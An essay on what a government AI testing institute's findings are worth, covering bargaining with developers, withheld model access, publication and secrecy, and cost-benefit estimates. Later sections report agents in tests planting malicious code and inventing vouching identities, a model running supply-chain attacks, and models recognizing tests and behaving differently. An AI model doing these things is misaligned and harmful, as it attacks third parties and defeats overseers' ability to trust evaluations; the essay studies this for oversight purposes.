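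An institute can combine the threat of regulation with the threat of bad publicity and the offer of help. Let *D* be the expected damage from bad publicity if the company refuses, and *B* the value of the help it would lose. The company then complies when C < pR + D + B. If the probability of regulation is still 0.05 and there is no publicity, help worth £4 million would be enough to make the company comply.

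AISI bargains mostly by offering help. British ministers have rejected a law to require testing, so the threat of regulation is weak, and AISI can't carry out that threat itself. A threat to publish is also hard to use, because a company that gets bad publicity may stop cooperating, and the institute loses the threat once it has published.

### Regulating by threat

Some regulators deliberately use threats instead of rules. In *Agency Threats*, the law professor Tim Wu (2011) defended this practice for industries that are changing quickly, as AI is now, when the facts are unclear. A rule made too early may lock in a mistake for years, while doing nothing gives up public oversight at a critical time.

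One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, the chairman of America's communications regulator, who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The regulator then investigated a small telephone company for allegedly blocking internet calls. According to *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), the company made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 to end the investigation and never admitted wrongdoing.

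Wu defines a threat as requiring some warning of official action, which excludes studies and reports. An AI institute without regulatory power therefore can't make such a threat by itself, but its findings can make another body's threat more believable or show that the threat has no good basis.

Brito thinks Wu offers a false choice, because an agency that lacks facts can investigate first, and American law allows emergency rules when time is short. He also objects that threats give officials power without predictable procedures, and describes a toy manufacturer that went out of business after threats from a safety regulator. His objection is a good argument for testing institutes, since they supply facts that would let a government replace threats with rules.

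Another danger is that regulators make a habit of threats. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) compares America's communications regulator, which soon turned its threats into binding rules, with the Food and Drug Administration, which relied on informal guidance for software in medical devices. That guidance became outdated as computers changed. The paper recommends using threats only briefly, as a step toward binding law.

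The American government tried something close to Wu's method in June 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came less than two weeks after export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, CNN).

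The model of voluntary agreements predicts this. OpenAI had seen from Anthropic's shutdown that the government would act and how much a company could lose. The request concerned only OpenAI, so it couldn't leave the burden to its rivals. OpenAI may also have agreed with the government about the risk, since both reportedly regarded OpenAI's model as "on par" with Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach "proactive but volatile" and described a shift toward ad hoc control, which is close to Brito's complaint.

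### The interruption of British access

AISI was in an unusually good position in the spring of 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it was the only government organization outside America to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing. By autumn, the US government had shown that it could easily take that position away.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The company said that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The American nonprofit METR was able to test the model. AISI had not lost access to every developer, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release the same week.

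On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

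The White House's stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Politico). This is a reasonable use of early access, since it gives defenders more time to prepare. But the extra time is also valuable to Britain, whose banks and hospitals face the same attackers.

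A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished theirs. It also doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5.1 was withheld from AISI before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI was allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organizations after a US government review.

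Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of Washington, because of an incident that AISI reported in August, or both. AISI said that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic accepted that its security controls and the model's behavior had both contributed, and paused some outside cyber tests.

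The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A Cabinet Office spokesperson added that no country could tackle these risks alone, according to The Next Web. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American developers were turning protectionist. Public restraint is sensible for a government that hopes to regain access, but it also shows developers that they can exclude AISI with few consequences.

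On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after the model's launch, and may still not have received it.

Anthropic's choice makes sense given how much leverage each government had. The US government could take Anthropic's products off the market again, while AISI could offer useful tests and, at worst, criticize the company publicly. Legal power might not have helped Britain much. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not get Mythos 5.1. ENISA can't use the AI Office's powers, and those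 powers may not cover a model that a company offers only to Americans.

### What restored access

The only published explanation for the reversal is behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes this account to the Telegraph. The evidence is thin, and a British minister would have good reason to want the credit. The Reuters story in The Straits Times also relied on the Telegraph, and representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

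AISI's expertise can't explain the timing, because the institute knew about as much on 24 September as on 11 October. But the expertise may still have been necessary, because without it Narayan would have been asking for a favor. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If American officials agreed, Narayan could argue that keeping AISI out would deprive America of good tests that Britain would pay for.

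The companies also had some interest in restoring access. Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to bring in international partners as quickly as possible. But neither company is reported to have lobbied for AISI, and a company that had just been through a fight with Washington had good reason to avoid another.

The change may also have needed little persuasion. The White House had asked developers to wait for American reviews, and those reviews might have finished. The administration's attitude was also shifting, and on 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Diplomacy is still the best guess, because Narayan's lobbying is the only reported attempt to change the decision, but a single newspaper report isn't conclusive.

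At least one developer cooperated fully afterwards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) used versions of the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, which an outside tester normally can't get without the developer's help.

### The pressure to soften findings

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may hesitate to offend them, which gives them leverage. Suppose continued access to a developer's models is worth £50 million to the public. A blunt report on one model is worth £3 million more than a tactful one, but raises by 10 percentage points the chance that the developer will end access. Being blunt then gains £3 million but loses an expected £5 million, so even an institute that cared only about the public would soften the report.

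The calculation changes if an institute softens its findings habitually, because ministers and buyers who know about the habit will discount everything it publishes. If this reduces the value of access by a fifth, the public loses £10 million. An institute could therefore do better by committing in advance to publish certain kinds of result, so that no developer can expect special treatment and no single report looks like an attack.

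A comparable arrangement outside government shows how a developer could influence a report. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its Mythos 5.1 tests, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. METR disclosed all of this, and there is no sign that Anthropic removed anything important, but readers can't tell what the first draft said.

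The best evidence that AISI doesn't soften its findings is that it has published ones that embarrass developers. In late September, while the White House's request was in force, it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers in 29.2 percent of simulations, creating fake identities and submitting malicious code (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI was in a poor position to lose OpenAI as well at that moment. Its August report on Mythos 5 was just as unflattering.

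Reports about a model's behavior and weak safeguards are better evidence of an institute's independence than reports about its capability. A company may not mind a government laboratory announcing that its model is the best in the world at hacking, since customers can read that as praise for the model's general ability. A finding that the model attacks people without permission is less useful for marketing.

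Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI within weeks of AISI's August report. No public evidence shows that this was retaliation, and the White House's request and the pause in cyber tests are both plausible explanations. But other institutes could become more cautious if they believe AISI lost access to the model because its report was harsh, even if they are wrong.

AISI's decision to leave company names out of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* could reflect deference. Outsiders can't count the findings AISI decided not to publish, which is a harder problem. An auditor with a right to see AISI's documents could compare drafts with published reports and check whether AISI treats companies whose cooperation it needs more gently than developers of open-weight models, which it can test without permission.

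### What developers get in return

Developers have reasons to want the tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". CEPA says institutes have national security information that developers lack. A company can't easily judge whether its model would help someone build a weapon if the relevant facts are secret. Google DeepMind has signed a new research agreement with AISI, which suggests it expects to benefit from the relationship beyond any single launch.

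A developer can also gain credibility from testing, but only if the tester might fail it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product's safeguards are sound, and the institute approves 90 percent of products with sound safeguards and 20 percent of those with weak ones. Its approval raises the buyer's estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent. If the institute approved 90 percent of products with weak safeguards too, its approval would leave the estimate at 50 percent. A developer with good safeguards therefore gains less credibility from approval when the institute is lenient with its competitors.

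This reply is weaker for developers with poor safeguards. They most need testing, but they may be less willing than others to volunteer for it because they gain from a lenient tester or from none. Connor Attridge, a visiting researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told PoliticsHome he worried that competitive pressure would stop some of Anthropic's rivals from taking as much care as Anthropic had with Mythos.

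A developer also loses less by refusing AISI when it can turn to other testers. If AISI's tests are worth £10 million to a company and the next best tester's are worth £7 million, refusing AISI costs the company only £3 million. Anthropic could get METR's opinion of Mythos 5.1, and reportedly gave access to American organizations comparable to AISI. AISI's leverage therefore depends on what it can do that others can't. Its long series of results on earlier models may count for more with American companies than its British security clearances, since those companies can consult their own government.

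### Talks between governments

Technical knowledge could help Britain as it tries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with other G20 countries in 2027. Britain can't impose regulation on America or China, so it has little to threaten them with, but it can offer testing methods, training and results to governments that lack their own. Those governments might otherwise have to rely on what developers or the two leading AI powers tell them.

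Knowledge matters most if the compact includes promises that someone can check. A government tempted to break one faces a similar choice to the developer in the first example. Suppose it would lose 8 by keeping the promise and 100 if caught breaking it. If other countries have a 5 percent chance of detecting a breach, it expects to gain by cheating. If better tests raise the chance to 15 percent, it is better off keeping the promise. But no test can raise the chance if the government refuses to give inspectors access to its models.

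Technical findings can matter a great deal in negotiations, but they don't always make agreement easier, as the talks on nuclear testing show. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. Within months, American data from new underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easier to detect, but allowed them underground.

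Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could be an "honest broker" on technical questions because neither AI superpower created it. They suggest it work on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The role is plausible, but countries may doubt the neutrality of an institute that needs American permission to see the newest American models.

Keegan McBride's criticism of British dependence on AISI rests on the view that America increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, Washington may see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Access to models can also become a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to testing. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it regulated online speech less.

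RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly treats access to models as a national security matter. The more Britain relies on that access, the more it has to lose if Washington objects to the compact. Narayan wasn't deterred in October, and planned to say in a speech the day after the Telegraph's report that the leading developers couldn't be left to regulate themselves. But a binding international agreement would provoke Washington more than a speech would. Britain would be harder to pressure if AISI did more work that doesn't need American permission, such as testing open-weight models and developing the verification methods the compact would require.

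## Publication, secrecy and information that does harm

An institute can bargain only with parties it can identify and talk to, but publication also reaches people who have never dealt with it. Some of them have power over developers that the institute lacks. Customers can choose another product, investors can sell their shares, researchers can check a result and build on it, and voters can support a candidate who promises regulation.

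### Readers with power of their own

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists better public understanding and a "responsible debate" among the reasons for publishing AISI's results. Others have passed some of these results on. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI research, reported AISI's measurement of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, used an earlier AISI test of an Anthropic model in the debate over safety standards. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reported that the model could match human experts at interpreting DNA when it had the right tools, and that publicly known tricks defeated its safeguards in most cases.

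Investors respond to some official data too. In "Pollution as News" (1995), James Hamilton studied the day in 1989 when the American government first published how much toxic waste individual factories released. Companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of an AI institute's reports, so their effect on sales, share prices and votes is unknown.

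Publication costs little because any number of readers can use the same finding. If 100 small organizations each have a hundredth of the department's stake in the hardening example, and 30 percent of them act on a published alarm, publication adds 0.3 × £23.9 million, or about £7.2 million, without another test.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known study of publication concerns restaurant hygiene. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to post the card, while others at first left it voluntary. The county had inspected restaurants before, but diners rarely saw the results. The cards mainly changed who could see the findings, so this is a good case for judging publication separately from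 testing.

In "The Effect of Information on Product Quality" (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, though inspectors might simply have become more generous. As a check, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grade cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

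Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the last result in "New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading" (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared, so admissions there would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. When they made the same comparison for other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. The 20 percent reduction also did not hold up with fuller hospital data or with separate records of illnesses that doctors must report.

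The reanalysis dealt with illness, so it does not affect the evidence on revenue. Diners probably responded to the cards, and restaurants had good reason to raise their scores, but it is doubtful that fewer people got sick. A developer could likewise improve its score on a published test without making its product much safer. AI institutes also have a harder job than the county did. Diners saw a single letter on the door when choosing where to eat, whereas AISI publishes long technical posts and sometimes removes the companies' names. The county could also close a dirty restaurant, while AISI has no regulatory power.

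### The halt at CAISI

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, the officials worried that advanced models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

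Security may not have been the only motive. The Journal's unnamed sources described a dispute inside the administration, in which some officials complained that the order assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group. An office that wins such a dispute has its own reasons to want less press coverage of its rival.

The halt wasn't total. CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and the model's Chinese developer planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models, which the study didn't name, averaged 76.2 percent. The assessment was useful to anyone thinking of downloading Kimi K3, but it couldn't help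 a company choose between two American models.

Selective publication also makes silence hard to interpret. If CAISI published every result, a missing report would suggest that it hadn't tested the model. Under the June instruction, silence about an American model could mean that CAISI had found nothing wrong, had found something alarming or had never tested it.

Within weeks, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings benefit other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also pointed out that the executive order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share its assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure and asked only that CAISI be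 free to publish "to the extent possible". His case was mostly about American competitiveness, so he could make it without accusing any American company of being unsafe. In August, according to ABC News, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The administration has also withheld the rules for its voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records "very partly" revealed the framework. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

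In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. AISI is close to Downing Street too, but it publishes, so outsiders can compare what its testers found with what ministers did. Nobody outside government can make that comparison for most of CAISI's recent work. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, the public knows of CAISI's favorable opinion of the safeguards only because Anthropic reported it.

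ABC News compared CAISI with the agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its data and sets national safety standards. CAISI would need a new law to set binding standards, but it published evaluations for years without one.

### What secrecy protects

Institutes have good reasons to keep some things secret. Publishing a working method of bypassing a safeguard is dangerous until the developer fixes the safeguard. Test questions lose much of their value once developers can train models on them. Some tests draw on intelligence that officials can't reveal. An institute also has to protect what companies tell it in confidence, especially if it depends on their goodwill.

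These reasons support secrecy about methods more than about conclusions. Nobody can learn to hack from a model's hacking score, although a criminal could use the score to choose a model. By June 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos's abilities and AISI had published detailed results, so CAISI could have hidden little from attackers by staying quiet about the model. Biology is a harder case, because a report that a model can help with a specific step in making a weapon might itself be a useful hint.

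Security is a weaker reason for hiding the testing framework. Rules about who receives a model and for how long are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, although developers might aim just below a published threshold.

Secrecy harms those who could have used the findings, including hospitals choosing software, power companies whose staff lack security clearances, state regulators and members of Congress drafting bills. It also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests, which may be the greatest harm while the science is young. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on "opaque judgment". On this view, it is too early to leave the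 question to auditors who report privately, because they don't yet have an agreed way to audit.

Software security has a compromise that would suit many findings. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the company that makes the product, waits for a fixed period (often 90 days) and then publishes. In 2025 the AI Security Institute explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It works best when the developer can repair the product for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't repair the copies people already have, so those copies will still have the flaw however long the researcher waits.

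### How information can make people worse off

Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers a person's expected result applies to one person deciding alone. In "The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity" (1971), Jack Hirshleifer showed how this can fail to hold for a group. He considered what happens when people learn early something they would all learn eventually, such as next season's weather.

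Suppose two companies each have £100 million, and an attack will cost one of them £64 million. Each is equally likely to be the victim, and neither can prevent the attack. While neither knows which it will be, both will agree to split the loss, which leaves each with a certain £68 million. If an institute announces the victim before they sign, the other company will refuse to share. Viewed from before the announcement, each company then has an even chance of ending up with £100 million or £36 million, instead of a certain £68 million.

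The average is still £68 million, but people who dislike risk would rather have that sum for certain. Economists often represent this dislike by valuing money at its square root. The gamble is then worth (√100 + √36) / 2 = 8, the same as £64 million for certain. The announcement has made each company worse off by the equivalent of £4 million, even though it was true and cost nothing.

The result depends on the companies being able to do nothing but trade. If either could have prevented the attack by spending £20 million, both would have spent it without the announcement and kept £80 million. With the announcement, only the victim spends it, and each company's prospects are equivalent to a guaranteed £89.7 million. Hirshleifer's problem is therefore a reason to let people buy insurance before an institute announces a danger that nobody can reduce, but a weak reason to hide a flaw that someone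 can fix.

Publication can also do harm by informing attackers. In the hardening example with a 5 percent chance of danger, suppose a second organization faces the same harm but can't harden its systems. The probability that the model is dangerous and the test catches it is 0.04. If publishing the attack along with the alarm increases the harm from a dangerous model by half, the harm to the department, which hardens, rises from 200 to 300, adding 0.04 × 100 = 4 to its expected loss. The harm to the second organization rises from 1,000 to 1,500, adding 0.04 × 500 = 20.

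A private warning to the department would have been worth £23.9 million. Publication adds £24 million of expected loss, so the two organizations together end up £0.1 million worse off than if nobody had tested the model. The organization that couldn't respond bears most of the damage. An institute deciding whether to publish details should therefore consider both how many people can protect themselves and how many can't.

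### False reassurance

A test can do harm even if no attacker reads the results, if the people who rely on it think it is better than it is. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 percent. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of £100 million, and hardening has an expected loss of £60 million + 0.1 × £200 million = £80 million, so the department hardens by default.

The institute now offers a test that everyone believes catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. After a clear result, the department puts the chance of danger at 0.02 / 0.83, or 2.4 percent. That is below the 7.5 percent at which hardening becomes worthwhile, so the department cancels the hardening. It expects the test to cut its loss from 80 to 46.2.

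In fact the test catches only 20 percent of dangerous models. There are three ways for the department to lose money:

- The model is dangerous and the test catches it: 0.02 × 260 = 5.2
- The model is dangerous and the test clears it: 0.08 × 1,000 = 80
- The model is safe and the test flags it: 0.09 × 60 = 5.4

The expected loss is £90.6 million, which is £10.6 million more than if the department had never heard of the test. The next table shows how the expected loss changes with the true catch rate when the department still believes the rate is 80 percent.

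| Dangerous models the test really catches | Expected loss (£ million) | Value of the test (£ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 46.2 | 33.8 |
| 60% | 61.0 | 19.0 |
| 40% | 75.8 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 90.6 | −10.6 |
| 0% | 105.4 | −25.4 |

The test does harm if it catches fewer than about 34 percent of dangerous models, more because the department overestimates that rate than because of the test itself. If the department knew that the true rate was 20 percent, it would put the chance of danger after a clear result at 9 percent and harden anyway. The test would then be worth nothing instead of minus 10.6.

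False reassurance hurts only people who would otherwise have been careful. In the original example, with a 5 percent chance of danger, the department does nothing by default. A test that catches 20 percent of dangerous models still lowers its expected loss from 50 to 48.3, because a result that shows no danger can't make the department any less careful. An institute's weak tests are therefore most dangerous when the results reach its most cautious readers.

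### Models that recognize a test

An institute could badly overestimate its catch rate if models behave differently when tested. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models that don't recognize it and none of those that do. If three-quarters of dangerous models recognize it, the true catch rate is 0.25 × 80, or 20 percent, as in the example. The test starts to do harm once about 57 percent recognize it.

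Models have become good at working out where they are. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and took measures to stop it from learning about its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not show that the agent behaved better because it recognized where it was.

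AISI came closer to the latter in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how its researchers replayed a scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and more often stated that they were being tested. A developer could fairly cite the lower attack rate as progress, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the models behave better or have become better at detecting tests. A model that holds back because it suspects a test may not hold back in ordinary use. Believing that the target was imaginary doesn't seem to fully excuse Mythos 5's attacks, since telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower its attack rate.

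A model can pass a safety test it should fail even if it never recognizes that it is being tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that it lacks an ability. A model that can break into a network in 1 percent of attempts will fail ten test attempts in a row about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 times with it has a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once.

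"The model failed ten attempts within a fixed budget" is therefore a more accurate conclusion than "the model can't do this", though a headline or a minister's briefing may easily turn the first into the second. An institute can reduce this risk by stating its catch rate cautiously and by having colleagues plant known dangers for its testers to find. Readers may ignore a cautious institute's all-clear results, but in the example above that does much less harm than believing bad ones.

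### When testing itself does damage

The unauthorized actions that AISI reported in August 2026 took place over about three days in July, while its researchers were comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them. The researchers had given the agents access to the internet, as a real attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in the worst case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages that later agents found and used. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and staff shut down every run within an hour. They found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

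AISI had left the internet open to the agents, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and failed to reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for these tests.

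The expected damage from this kind of risk should be subtracted from the value of a test. If a test worth £23.9 million has a 1 percent chance of causing £500 million of damage, its net value is £18.9 million. If the chance is above about 4.8 percent, it would be better not to run the test. The chance of damage is hard to estimate, and it probably rises with the abilities that make a model worth testing.

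The incident was the first time AISI had seen deception this clear in the real world without specific prompting, and its simulations might not have revealed it. By publishing the details, AISI gave other testers a chance to correct the same weaknesses in their own systems, since many had made similar choices about internet access and filters. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing.

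AISI used the pause in its riskiest cyber tests to tighten its controls on internet access, start monitoring tests as they ran and review how it designed them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It then resumed most of its testing. If readiness is worth £4.8 million a year, as in the earlier example, two months without any tests would cost £0.8 million, a small price for avoiding a serious accident.

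The new controls could hurt AISI's testing more than the pause. A criminal's agent can use the whole internet, so an agent tested with restricted access may fail at something the criminal's could do. AISI says it wants to keep its tests realistic within the new limits. If it can't, the safer tests will miss more dangers, and AISI will need to tell the people who rely on them how much the share of dangers they detect has fallen.

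## Estimating what an institute's information is worth

An institute's net value is the improvement its findings make to other people's decisions, minus the money it spends and the harm it causes, including any damage done by its tests. Nobody can observe this value directly, but a government can estimate it one decision at a time.

### Working through the decisions

The first step is to list the decisions that an institute's findings could affect. The AI Security Institute says evaluations matter partly because they prepare governments and advance the science of evaluation. Estimating the value of preparedness requires tying it to a specific decision, such as whether a department hardens its systems. Better evaluation science has value only through the decisions that later tests improve.

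For each decision, let G be the average gain if the decision-maker acts on the findings, with false alarms already subtracted. Let w be the probability that she acts with the institute's help, and n the probability that she would have done the same without it. Let H be the expected harm from the institute's work, and C its running cost. Then:

Net value = Σ G × (w − n) − H − C

The table applies this to an imaginary institute over one year, using invented figures in £ million. The second row assumes ten tests like the one in the hardening example.

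| Decision | Gain if acted on | Chance with the institute | Chance without it | Value added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers repair weak safeguards | 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 12.0 |
| Departments harden their systems | 239 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 47.8 |
| Banks strengthen their recovery plans | 400 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| Auditors adopt a better standard | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The four rows add up to £89.8 million. Subtracting £5 million for a 1 percent chance of a £500 million testing accident and £66 million for running costs leaves £18.8 million.

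Developers act on findings more often than anyone else in the table, but they would have made most of the repairs anyway. The findings add more value through the banks' plans, although they change only one decision in twenty. The total depends heavily on how much difference the institute makes to each decision. If it makes half as much, the value added falls to 44.9 and the institute loses 26.1 a year.

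### Breaking even

When the probabilities are this uncertain, it can help to work backwards and calculate how much the institute would have to reduce risk to cover its costs. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million a year. If we consider a single possible loss of £10 billion, the institute would cover its costs by lowering the yearly probability of that loss by 66 / 10,000 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to 1.34 percent.

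That assumes people act on every finding. If they act on only a fraction of the findings, the findings need a proportionally larger effect. The table shows how many percentage points the findings would have to take off the probability if everyone acted on them. The last two columns use the rates at which American cities adopted changes to messages they already sent (67 percent) and new messages (12 percent).

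| Possible loss | Full uptake | 67 percent uptake | 12 percent uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1 billion | 6.6 | 9.9 | 55 |
| £10 billion | 0.66 | 0.99 | 5.5 |
| £100 billion | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.55 |

With a £1 billion loss and low uptake, AISI could break even only if the loss were more likely than not to begin with. With a £100 billion loss, it could break even at any of these rates by making a fairly small difference. CAISI would need to make less of a difference than AISI because its budget is $10 million. At full uptake, it would break even by reducing the probability of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points.

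The budget is the only firm figure for AISI among the numbers behind this table, and even it may understate the cost. AISI lists its access to public computing power separately from its funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also note that it recruits technical staff for less than private companies pay. If those people would otherwise have done equally useful safety work in industry, the country gives up more than their salaries. The uptake rates were measured, but for letters and emails rather than for AISI. The size of the loss and the reduction in its probability are guesses.

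The nearest official figure for the loss is the estimate in DSIT's annual report that cyberattacks cost the British economy nearly £15 billion a year. A 0.44 percent reduction in that total would equal AISI's budget. But the total includes all cyberattacks, many of which have nothing to do with advanced AI.

Breaking even is also a low standard if the same money would do more elsewhere. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects that used AI for cyber defense have helped the government find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. Expanding such a project might be a better use of £66 million, partly because the government doesn't have to persuade anyone else to make the repairs.

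Ministers more often decide whether to add or cut £10 million than whether to close an institute, so they need to know what that £10 million would change. Because a sensible institute does its most important tests first, AISI could be worth far more than its whole budget even if its last £10 million were wasted.

### Ways to overestimate

It is easy to count the same benefit twice when a finding prompts more than one response. Suppose a weakness would cause £100 million of harm. A finding leads the developer to attempt a repair, which has an 80 percent chance of preventing the harm, and leads banks to take precautions, which have a 50 percent chance. Adding the expected savings of £80 million and £50 million gives £130 million, which is more than the harm at stake. If the two responses succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the finding's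 expected saving is £90 million.

An enormous assumed loss can justify almost any budget. If the loss is £1 trillion, AISI breaks even by reducing its probability by about 1 in 15,000, and no conceivable study could show whether it had done so. The same reasoning would support an institute ten times the size. It can also count against AISI. If the institute's tests raised the probability of that loss by 1 in 10,000, through an accident or false reassurance, the expected damage would be £100 million, more than the budget.

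Large benefits cause the same problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates implying that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. AISI would cover its £66 million cost if public trust in its work secured 0.17 percent of that sum, but the same calculation would apply to any other scheme with the same cost that claimed to build trust.

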